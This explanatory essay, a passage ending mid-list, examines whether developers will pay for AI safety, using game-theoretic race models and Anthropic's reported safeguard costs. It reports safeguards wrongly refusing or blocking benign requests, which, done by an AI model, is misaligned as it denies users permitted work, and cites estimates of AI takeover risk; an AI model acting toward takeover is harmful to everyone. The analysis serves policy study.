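# Will people pursue safe and beneficial AI, even where it is technically possible?

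## How does willingness differ from technical possibility?

Researchers usually treat the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) as the technical problem of building systems that reliably do what people intend and do not cause serious harm. A separate question is whether companies, governments and the public would choose such systems once someone knew how to build them. The answer depends on what they would have to give up for safety and on what competitors do.

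Suppose a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, has finished a new model and has a safeguard that works. Fitting and testing the safeguard would delay the model's release by two months, and a rival with a similar model is one month behind. The company would reach the market a month before the rival if it released now, but a month after if it waited and the rival did not. If both companies took the two months, the company would keep its lead and both models would be safer. The company has the technical ability to add the safeguard, but it may be unwilling to do so because it has no assurance that the rival would wait.

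### Feasibility, cost and willingness

The case involves three questions: whether anyone can build a safe system, what people would give up by choosing it over an unsafe one, and whether those who decide will accept that loss. Technical feasibility here means that someone can build a safe or beneficial system, however much they must give up to do so. Willingness means that those who decide will build it, wait for it or adopt it, given what they must give up and what others do.

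OpenAI developed a watermark for text from its chatbot, ChatGPT, a hidden pattern that would let software recognise the text, but held back from releasing it. According to the Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, the tool had been ready for about a year by 2024, and one insider said that release was "just a matter of pressing a button". The programmer Simon Willison (2024) thought OpenAI's own surveys explained the delay. People worldwide favoured a detection tool by four to one, but nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the chatbot less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. OpenAI also had a technical reason to hesitate, because the watermark survived light paraphrasing but held up less well against translation or wholesale rewording. The watermark was therefore only partly feasible, and an outsider cannot tell how much each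 reason mattered.

People may also be willing to make AI safe before anyone knows how. No developer, however willing, claims to know how to control a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost everything. The head of the think tank CeSIA concedes this in a 2026 essay, *The current bottleneck is political will*, but argues that lack of will is the bigger problem for now. The essay cites ratings by SaferAI, an organisation that scores how well AI companies manage risk. The highest-scoring company, Anthropic, got 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%. Technical infeasibility can hardly explain that 24-point gap, since at least one company already follows each of those practices. It may well explain part of the remaining 41 points.

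Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety group Redwood Research, describes a similar change of mind in a passage the essay quotes. Five years earlier, he thought the problem of misaligned AI needed some deep insight. He now sees about 40 measures that would probably remove much of the problem, none of which seems very hard, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or appetite for. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt estimated a roughly 45% risk of an AI takeover if the world tries about as hard as it does today, and a 7% risk under a strong, enforced international agreement with a slowdown. These are one researcher's judgements, and he has since lowered his estimate of the reduction. Part of the reduction would also come from technical work, because a slowdown gives researchers time to finish and apply their methods. The essay's author runs an organisation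 that lobbies policymakers and says readers should discount his view accordingly.

### The alignment tax

Researchers use "alignment tax" to mean the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safe AI system compared with the best unsafe alternative. In the opening case the tax is two months. The word "tax" can mislead, according to *Alignment Tax* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place. No government collects it, and much of it takes the form of developers' time, additional computing or a less capable product. *Alignment Tax* also describes two extremes. With no tax, a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe makes it useless, so the choice is between an unsafe system and none. Most people in the field expect something in between.

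Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. One is the technical work of reducing it, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by finding more efficient ways to align the existing kinds. The other is to pay it. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* describes paying as persuading individual companies or governments to bear the tax, or helping groups coordinate to bear it together. In the opening case, engineers who cut the delay from two months to two weeks would reduce the tax, and the company could then install the safeguard and still release first. If the company and its rival instead agreed to take two months each, the tax would stay the same and both would pay it.

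Technical progress and social coordination can each make up for weakness in the other. Christiano illustrates this with a rough model in Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*. He measures a system's efficiency by comparing its cost with that of the cheapest system able to do the same task, and its safety by the share of its output that serves its user's ends. If researchers can build systems that are fully efficient and fully safe, it hardly matters how badly society coordinates. If safe systems are less efficient, people who use unsafe ones grow richer faster, and the difference compounds. Christiano estimates that a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply the relative influence of unsafe systems by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade. By that estimate, unsafe systems that began with 1% of the world's resources would hold about a quarter of them after ten years at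 the low end, and about nine tenths at the high end.

He therefore thinks that society has a good chance of coping with a 10% efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems, and little chance of coping with a tenfold one. Informal pressure might be enough for the small gap, because engineers prefer to work on projects they believe in. Regulation would also only need to make unsafe projects slightly harder. A tenfold gap would require controls so strict that he doubts any international agreement could achieve them. He concludes that raising safe systems from 10% to 90% efficiency matters more than raising them from 1% to 10%, because at 10% social measures would probably still fail. The percentages are guesses. He also allows an exception for a developer so far ahead that it could use a very inefficient safe system and still finish first. The opening case is a smaller example, since a three-month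 lead would have covered the delay.

The influence runs in the other direction too. A developer that is willing to spend on safety research makes safety cheaper later, for itself and often for others. A race, in which being ahead of rivals brings a reward and each gains by going faster, tends to draw money and time away from that research. Low willingness today can thus leave a higher tax tomorrow. (The measured size of the tax, which differs a great deal from one safeguard to another, is the subject of the next section.)

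### Who decides

Developers have the most direct control because they choose what to train, how much to spend on testing and when to release. Investors pay for computing and staff, and can press managers for growth or for caution. Both groups care about harm to some extent. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) analyse companies as if they cared only about profit. They describe this as a worst case and do not find it plausible, because people who care about the effects of their products run, invest in and work for these companies.

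Employees control their own labour, which is scarce. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement titled *Pacing the frontier*, according to the reference list of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Job candidates also have influence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this account, but the mechanism is familiar in any tight labour market.

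Customers control revenue because they can refuse a product they think is unsafe or pay less for it, but they can only do this if they can tell whether it is safe. Askell and colleagues observe that a passenger cannot inspect aviation software, and that the buyer of a complex AI model is in much the same position. Governments can forbid a release, require tests, or make developers liable for the damage they cause. But governments may also lack the knowledge to judge a system, and a company facing one country's rules can often move to another. Voters choose governments but seldom decide anything about AI directly.

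Unsafe products can also harm people who did not buy them. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality, and companies tend to spend too little on preventing it because they do not bear its full cost. With AI, those outsiders may include people not yet born. Krueger (2023) argues in *Sociotechnical AI safety* that protection against human extinction is a common good, so no single developer has enough incentive to pay for it.

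### Two games

Even a developer willing to do its share for safety may hesitate if others will not do theirs. This can create a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than cooperation would. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of this problem. In both, a company and a rival each decide whether to be careful (install the safeguard) or careless (skip it). The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the company, and the second is its value to the rival. Higher numbers are better.

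**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Rival careful | Rival careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Company careless | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival is careful, the company gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being careless. If the rival is careless, the company gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being careless. The company does better by being careless in both cases, and the rival faces the same choice, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by being careful. This is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The game is called the prisoner's dilemma after a story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had studied the same structure in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*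 (1997).

**Stag hunt**

| | Rival careful | Rival careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Company careless | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a stag hunt, also called an assurance game or trust dilemma, the company does best by matching its rival. If the rival is careful, the company gets 4 for being careful and 3 for being careless. If the rival is careless, the company gets 1 for being careful and 2 for being careless. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both are careful and one where both are careless, and both prefer the first. The name comes from a fable that goes back to Rousseau, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can desert the other and catch a hare alone.

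The problems in the two tables have different remedies. Let *p* be the company's estimate of the probability that its rival will be careful. In the stag hunt, care is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and carelessness 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so care is the better choice when *p* exceeds one half. Anything that raises the company's confidence above that level solves the problem, such as open accounts of safety spending, inspections, or a credible promise to be careful if the other side is. Each company's caution, or lack of it, is evidence for the other, so confidence can keep rising or keep falling. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If being the only careful company were worth −1 instead of 1, the company would need to be more than 75% confident.

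The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma gives 1 + 2*p* for care and 2 + 2*p* for carelessness. Carelessness is ahead by one point however much the company trusts its rival, so only different payoffs can help. A fine of two points for carelessness would reduce its value from 4 to 2 against a careful rival and from 2 to 0 against a careless one, making care the better choice in both cases. Liability law, customers who punish unsafe products and a smaller alignment tax all have this effect. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) notes that companies are less tempted to skip precautions when these are cheaper and easier. Askell and colleagues add that every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse does not hold.

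Both tables simplify heavily. Real companies can be more or less careful, may neglect safety without deciding to, and often cannot see what a rival is doing. They also interact repeatedly, so each can respond to what the other does, which can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt.

Researchers disagree about which table fits AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as people across most tasks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds a prisoner's dilemma in the reasoning of those who favour racing to build it, and rejects that reasoning. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states racing to superintelligence face a trust dilemma, because winning would carry grave risks of war and of losing control of the system. The disagreement depends on whether a party that knew its rival would be careful would still prefer to be careless.

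### The main positions

Some writers expect competition to defeat good intentions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier, so whoever discards safety may reach superintelligence first. Others expect self-interest and reputation to mostly protect safety, because few people would pay much for a car without working brakes, and a company known for accidents loses customers, recruits and lawsuits. A third group thinks the mistake is restraint itself, meaning the choice to delay, limit or forgo a possible step in AI development or release. Some in this group argue that restraint gives up large benefits and lets less scrupulous rivals lead. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that early regulation would lock in bad rules because governments would be acting in haste.

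Many people hold a mix of these views. Amodei, for example, considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but expects concern for reputation to counteract much of it, and he still wants legislation to slow frontier AI development.

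## What does safety cost a developer, and when does it pay for itself?

The alignment tax on a current model has at least five parts: extra computing, useful requests wrongly refused, weaker performance, staff taken off other work, and delay. Anthropic offers the fullest figures for 2026 because it published measurements of its safeguards and then disclosed its finances when it filed to go public in October. Other developers' figures may differ.

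### What a safeguard takes away

Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to screen conversations with Claude, its family of AI models, for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version raised computing costs by 23.7%, and its successor adds about 1%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains the saving. The first version ran separate AI models over the text going in and coming out. The new one begins with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while it writes. The paper estimates that, for Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Only the traffic that the probe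 flags as suspicious, about 5.5%, goes on to a separate classifier. The 1% is an estimate for Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. The same classifier would make up a larger share of the cost of running a cheaper model.

Classifiers also refuse some harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues ran the new system for a month, from December 2025, on real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It flagged 0.05% of them for refusal, compared with 0.38% for the first version. Both figures include any queries that deserved refusal, so the share of queries wrongly refused is no higher than these.

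The problem returns with stronger models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that also covered areas such as cybersecurity, and tuned them conservatively so that it could release the model quickly. They triggered in just under 5% of sessions, which switched the response to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. (A session can contain many queries, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05%.) Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% fall in wrongly blocked cybersecurity requests, but some of that fall came from a looser rule that let customers search for software vulnerabilities, not from a more accurate classifier. In Fable 5.1's system card, which describes the model's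 tests and safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it had chosen a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and that it would continue to block some benign uses.

When Fable 5's safeguards divert a request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, the customer loses performance. Anthropic acknowledged in Fable 5's system card that the model performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, so the safeguards remove nearly all of its advantage there. Outside testers found a smaller loss on more general work, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. On Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those diverted to it. The combined score was 22.0%, which implies that about 15% of the tasks went to Opus. If Fable 5 would have passed those at its usual rate, the safeguards lowered the score by 0.8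 percentage points.

The same article reports a far larger drop on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. Weaker answers alone can hardly explain this, since the much older Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on those questions in a test by Cunningham and colleagues. Fable 5's testers probably counted many blocked questions as failures.

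Safety work also takes staff from other work. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and then began moving more than 100 others. The company has about 5,300 employees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), so 100 people are just under 2% of the total. Headcount understates the sacrifice because the first group came mainly from the teams that train and run the models, and the second included some senior technical leads.

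### The price of a query and of a month

Anthropic's prices and accounts give a rough estimate of these costs in dollars. Suppose a customer sends Fable 5.1 a query of 2,000 tokens, about three pages of text, and gets 500 tokens back. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the base price as $10 per million tokens in and $50 per million out, so the customer pays 2 cents for the query and 2.5 cents for the answer. The overhead applies to Anthropic's computing cost, which is presumably lower than the price, so a percentage of the price gives an upper limit on what the overhead costs Anthropic.

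The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports company-wide computing and infrastructure expenses of $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $1.49 billion a month. This is also an upper limit because it includes the cost of training new models.

| | Base | Added by a 1% overhead | Added by a 23.7% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 4.5 cents | 0.045 cents | 1.07 cents |
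| Computing bill for a month | $1.49 billion | $15 million | $354 million |

The cost of delay is harder to estimate. A company that postpones a new model still sells its old ones, so it loses only the growth the new model would have brought. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $5.65 billion a month. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) cites the analyst Henry Blodget's calculation that revenue grew 4% in September. At that rate, a month without growth costs about $230 million. Revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, or nearly 14% a month, which would put the cost at about $770 million. By Blodget's figures, revenue grew 88% in February. Applied to the first quarter's average revenue of about $1.6 billion a month, that rate puts the cost of a month's delay at $1.4 billion.

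These sums overstate the loss by attributing all growth to new models, but they also leave out customers who move to a rival during the wait, and a company that falls a month behind may stay behind for many months. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old earned more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. A month is a large part of that six-month period. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, it also warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and cause it to fall behind.

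On the third-quarter figures, a month's delay costs 15 to 50 times as much as running the 1% classifier for a month. Christiano thought society could probably cope with a 10% efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems. The new classifier is well within that limit, though the old one exceeded it. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, so it can evidently absorb an extra 1%. Competition puts much more pressure on safety measures that take time, such as longer testing or a postponed training run like the one Anthropic announced in November.

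### What makes safety pay

Some safety work improves the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In 2022, OpenAI used it to turn its text predictor GPT-3 into a model that followed instructions. People preferred the new model's answers, and it produced less toxic text. Developers needed no outside pressure to adopt the method, because customers wanted the models it produced.

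Business customers have strong reasons to want reliable systems, and they can leave quickly. Usage-based payments brought in 83% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Irish Times. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of revenue over nine months, and that many customers could cut or cancel their spending at any time. A serious failure of Anthropic's systems at one of those five customers would be expensive for the company.

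But customers can also leave because of a safeguard. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* lists problems with Fable's data retention among the reasons for the company's weak third quarter. Anthropic has since announced a system that monitors for misuse while the data stays in cloud storage the customer controls. The market rewarded Anthropic for making the safeguard less intrusive, not for having it.

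The reputational benefit of safety is similarly uneven. In June 2026, US export restrictions led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, for all customers. The company later warned investors that such measures could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners, employees and investors whatever the outcome, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A dispute with a government can therefore damage a developer's reputation, as an accident can, and outsiders may not be able to tell which of two developers is more careful.

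Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, including harm to people who never bought its product. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic's prospectus lists catastrophic risks from AI as a possible source of product liability. Amodei wants AI companies to be liable for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation, but he does not think liability alone can ensure safety. Courts must decide how far the duty of care extends, and California's suit against OpenAI may help settle the question. Insurance could strengthen the effect of liability if insurers charged careful developers less, because managers find a yearly bill harder to ignore than a remote loss. But insurers would have to be able to judge which developers were careful, and they would cap their payouts.

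### One provider, several firms

Most people meet a frontier model through some other company's product. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses this arrangement with a mathematical model published in October. One provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, for example travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot lowers their costs but sometimes gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency pays for the accident in lost reputation or penalties. Events run in a fixed order:

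1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to do for its own use.
4. The firms compete for customers.

If the provider trains on *n* examples and a firm on *k* of its own, the firm's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β. The term *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* scales the added cost of imperfect training, and β measures how fast training reduces accidents. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples help a firm less than its own do. At ρ = ½, 10,000 of the provider's examples help a firm as much as 100 of its own.

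Competition between the firms can push safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it sells more bookings, some of which it takes from other agencies. Those bookings add to the agency's sales but not to the industry's, because other agencies lose them. In Tsoy's formulas, a cut in a firm's costs is worth (2 + γ(*m* − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much to the firm as to the industry, where *m* is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike their products are. With five firms and γ = ½, the factor is 2.33. If β = 1, each firm then aims for about 53% more safety training than would maximise the industry's profits.

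Tsoy finds that more competition can also reduce total safety investment, because it shrinks each firm's profits and sales and so leaves less to gain from preventing accidents.

The provider has a different problem, which is that its training helps every firm at once, but it pays for the training before bargaining over fees and so collects only part of the benefit. If the two sides bargain as equals and the firms pay by subscription, the provider keeps half of the gain. If, in addition, ρ = ½ and the firms do some training of their own, the provider invests only about a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The firms would be willing to pay jointly for more, but each negotiates alone, which Tsoy calls a collective action problem.

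The provider may underinvest here, but it won't always. If it trains so much that the firms stop doing their own training, its reward depends on how much the firms value safety, and competition inflates that value. In the five-firm example, half of 2.33 is still more than 1, so the provider would slightly overinvest.

Tsoy assumes identical firms and a single provider with no rivals to race. He also assumes that more safety training never makes the AI model less useful. That can be true of human feedback, but it was not true of the classifiers that sent Fable 5's customers to Opus. Because he excludes catastrophic risks, his results concern everyday errors, where they give a good reason to expect some safety spending without any law.

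### The race to the top

Amodei believes that a safety-minded company can use competition to push other AI providers towards safer practices. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", rivals adopt the safety methods the company publishes, match its practices to attract staff, and face better-informed public oversight because the company discloses risks. His main example is recruitment, where people's stated reasons for joining Anthropic make rival companies more interested in its responsible practices. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media, and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to organise it.

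Some evidence fits this account. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. Safety engineering also spreads between rivals. For example, Cunningham and colleagues cite a two-stage filter that OpenAI had described in 2025. But Amodei doesn't say how many practices spread because of recruits, and companies copy each other for many reasons.

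Amodei admits that leading the field gives a company more influence over its rivals' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. This is Mowshowitz's main objection. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run a "race to the top" on safety, and so induces others to join both races. That is a bad trade if, as he believes, Anthropic's safety standards are still far from adequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, the strategy works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for leading.

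Mowshowitz likes the recruitment effect but doubts that candidates' stated reasons are reliable. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture, and may cite a safety practice to show that they do. Rival companies would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. He thinks the results are usually good anyway. However, the effect on rivals can fade if they stop believing that recruits care so much.

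The two men agree that reputation and recruitment can change what companies do. They disagree about whether the gain in safety is worth the lost time, and nobody has measured either. The accounts do show that delay is the main cost. A race to the top can easily spread a classifier with a 1% overhead, because a rival can match it at almost no expense. To match a month's delay, a rival would have to give up hundreds of millions of dollars with only another company's example to persuade it.

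### Which harms have a price

Developers have a commercial reason to prevent harm to their customers, because a business that gets wrong answers, or whose files leak, can pay less, change supplier or sue. The classifiers that block help with weapons of mass destruction, however, mostly protect other people. A customer who would never ask for such help doesn't benefit from them, but pays slightly more and is occasionally refused. The developer's commercial reward therefore has to come from reputation, recruitment and avoiding lawsuits.

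Even liability is limited for the largest harms, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Yeni Safak put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.5 trillion in October 2026. Suppose a company of that size takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm to the world is $100 billion, but the owners can lose at most $1.5 trillion, so their expected loss is $15 billion. If the possible damage were $100 trillion, their expected loss would still be $15 billion.

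## Why would a developer that wants safety still cut it?

A company that can lose no more than it is worth has a reason to neglect the largest harms. Stricter liability or more public-spirited owners might remove that reason, but a race between developers can create another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show that developers may cut safety even if they all regard a disaster as the worst possible result.

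### A race that everyone wants to survive

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number that sums up its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's system comes into use.

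A team gets 1 if its own system works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's system works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that would lose its market to the winner has a high enmity even if it doesn't hate its rival.

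Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's is higher than the runner-up's by an amount Δ. The leader chooses a safety level *s*, and the runner-up considers whether to overtake:

1. To finish first, the runner-up must choose a safety level below *s* − Δ. Its system would then work with a probability of just under *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth almost that much to it.
2. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*.
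3. It therefore stays behind only if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place. In the paper's formula, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster drops to 60%. With the same lead, the leader takes every precaution only if enmity is 0.2 or less.

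At an enmity of 0.5, both teams would gain if the leader took every precaution and the runner-up let it win. The leader would get 1 and the runner-up 0.5. But the runner-up could get almost 0.8 by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8 and finishing first. The leader foresees this and cuts its safety to 0.4, which leaves it with 0.4 and the runner-up with 0.2.

The model also applies to the company with a one-month lead and a safeguard that takes two months to install. If complete safety takes two months, the company's lead is 0.5 on the model's scale. It would install only half of the safeguard at an enmity of 1, and all of it at an enmity of 0.5 or less.

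### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from the range between 0 and a number µ. A high µ means that capability matters a lot compared with the speed a team can gain by skimping on safety. The random capabilities of *n* teams divide the range into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average size, so the average lead is µ/(*n* + 1). More teams therefore mean a smaller lead and less safety. With µ = 1, the paper's formulas give these figures:

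| Teams | Average lead | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% | 67% |

Five teams at an enmity of 0.5 are about as dangerous as two teams at an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge, as well as reducing enmity through, for example, shared discoveries or joint projects. They also suggest steering research towards kinds of AI where a team gains little by taking risks.

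The paper's abstract says that danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The results are less simple. For two teams, the chance of disaster is:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

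Complete ignorance is always the safest of the three cases. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when teams knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers in 2026 know much more about the difficulty.

Depending on enmity and µ, it can be safer for teams to know only their own capability or to know everyone's. A team that knows only its own takes risks when it is weak, so the danger is greatest when every team is weak. If teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes risks when a rival is close behind, which can happen at any level of capability. As µ grows, it becomes unlikely that every team is weak, so the danger falls faster when teams know only their own capability than when they know everyone's. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if they know only their own capability and µ is high, because the winner is then less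 likely to be weak.

### When luck matters

In this model the highest score always wins, so a tiny lead wins as surely as a huge one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. The state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the race's decisiveness. At *m* = 0, each state is equally likely to win. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1, 77% at *m* = 6 and 98% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the lead divided by enmity, capped at 1, which matches the earlier formula.

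Luck generally makes the race safer because cutting safety then raises a state's chance of winning by less. Luck also changes the effect of information. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. In the case they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer at *m* = 6.

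Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented some of that haste. Information had the opposite effect in the case of the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Its launch in October 1957 showed the Americans that a close rival was ahead, and they launched their own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to fit the model, and the cases show haste more clearly than neglect of safety.

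In another version, the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each side's precautions set back only itself but protect both. This version probably fits AI better than a race in which only the winner poses a danger, since several companies test and release powerful models at the same time.

According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that has fallen behind may gamble on a risky technology if it is both close to the leader in capability and very hostile to it. A state that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use the technology unless it catches up.

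### More companies, more computing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited stock of resources, such as computing, between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety reduces the risk of "doom". If the same total stock is split among more firms, the industry devotes more of it to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

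They also find that achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value is negative, yet the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

In a simple example with invented numbers, five equal firms race to build AGI. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and doom is worth −2 to every firm. If the risk of doom is 40%, achieving AGI is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 even to the winner, so every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that drops out while the others continue still expects to lose 0.8. If dropping out wouldn't change the risk, staying in gives the firm a one-in-five chance of winning and reduces its expected loss to 0.68. This may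 explain why some company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in building it. Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support common rules because these would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

The effect of limiting computing also depends on the critical number. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. With many firms, it also makes AGI more dangerous, but with few firms it makes AGI safer, because they spend enough of the extra resources on safety. A government that restricted computing in a market of two or three companies could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Nobody has established the critical number for the real industry, so a regulator cannot use the model to determine whether the industry is above or below it.

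### Three motives to hurry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each motive contributes to the race. In Gan's model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, if the labs put half of their computing power into this research, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan took both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrative.

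Delay has a benefit in the model because it gives safety research time to accumulate. Gan therefore asks how much an extra month must reduce the danger before a lab will accept the delay. He measures danger by adding up the hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has yet happened, over the whole period. For a racing lab, the required reduction is 8.3% a month, and it has three parts:

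- **Discounting, 0.25%.** Money is worth more now than later, at an assumed rate of 3% a year.
- **Harm to others, 0.5%.** A catastrophe would wipe out all three labs, but a lab that speeds up counts only its own loss. It therefore demands three times the reduction that the labs would require if they decided together.
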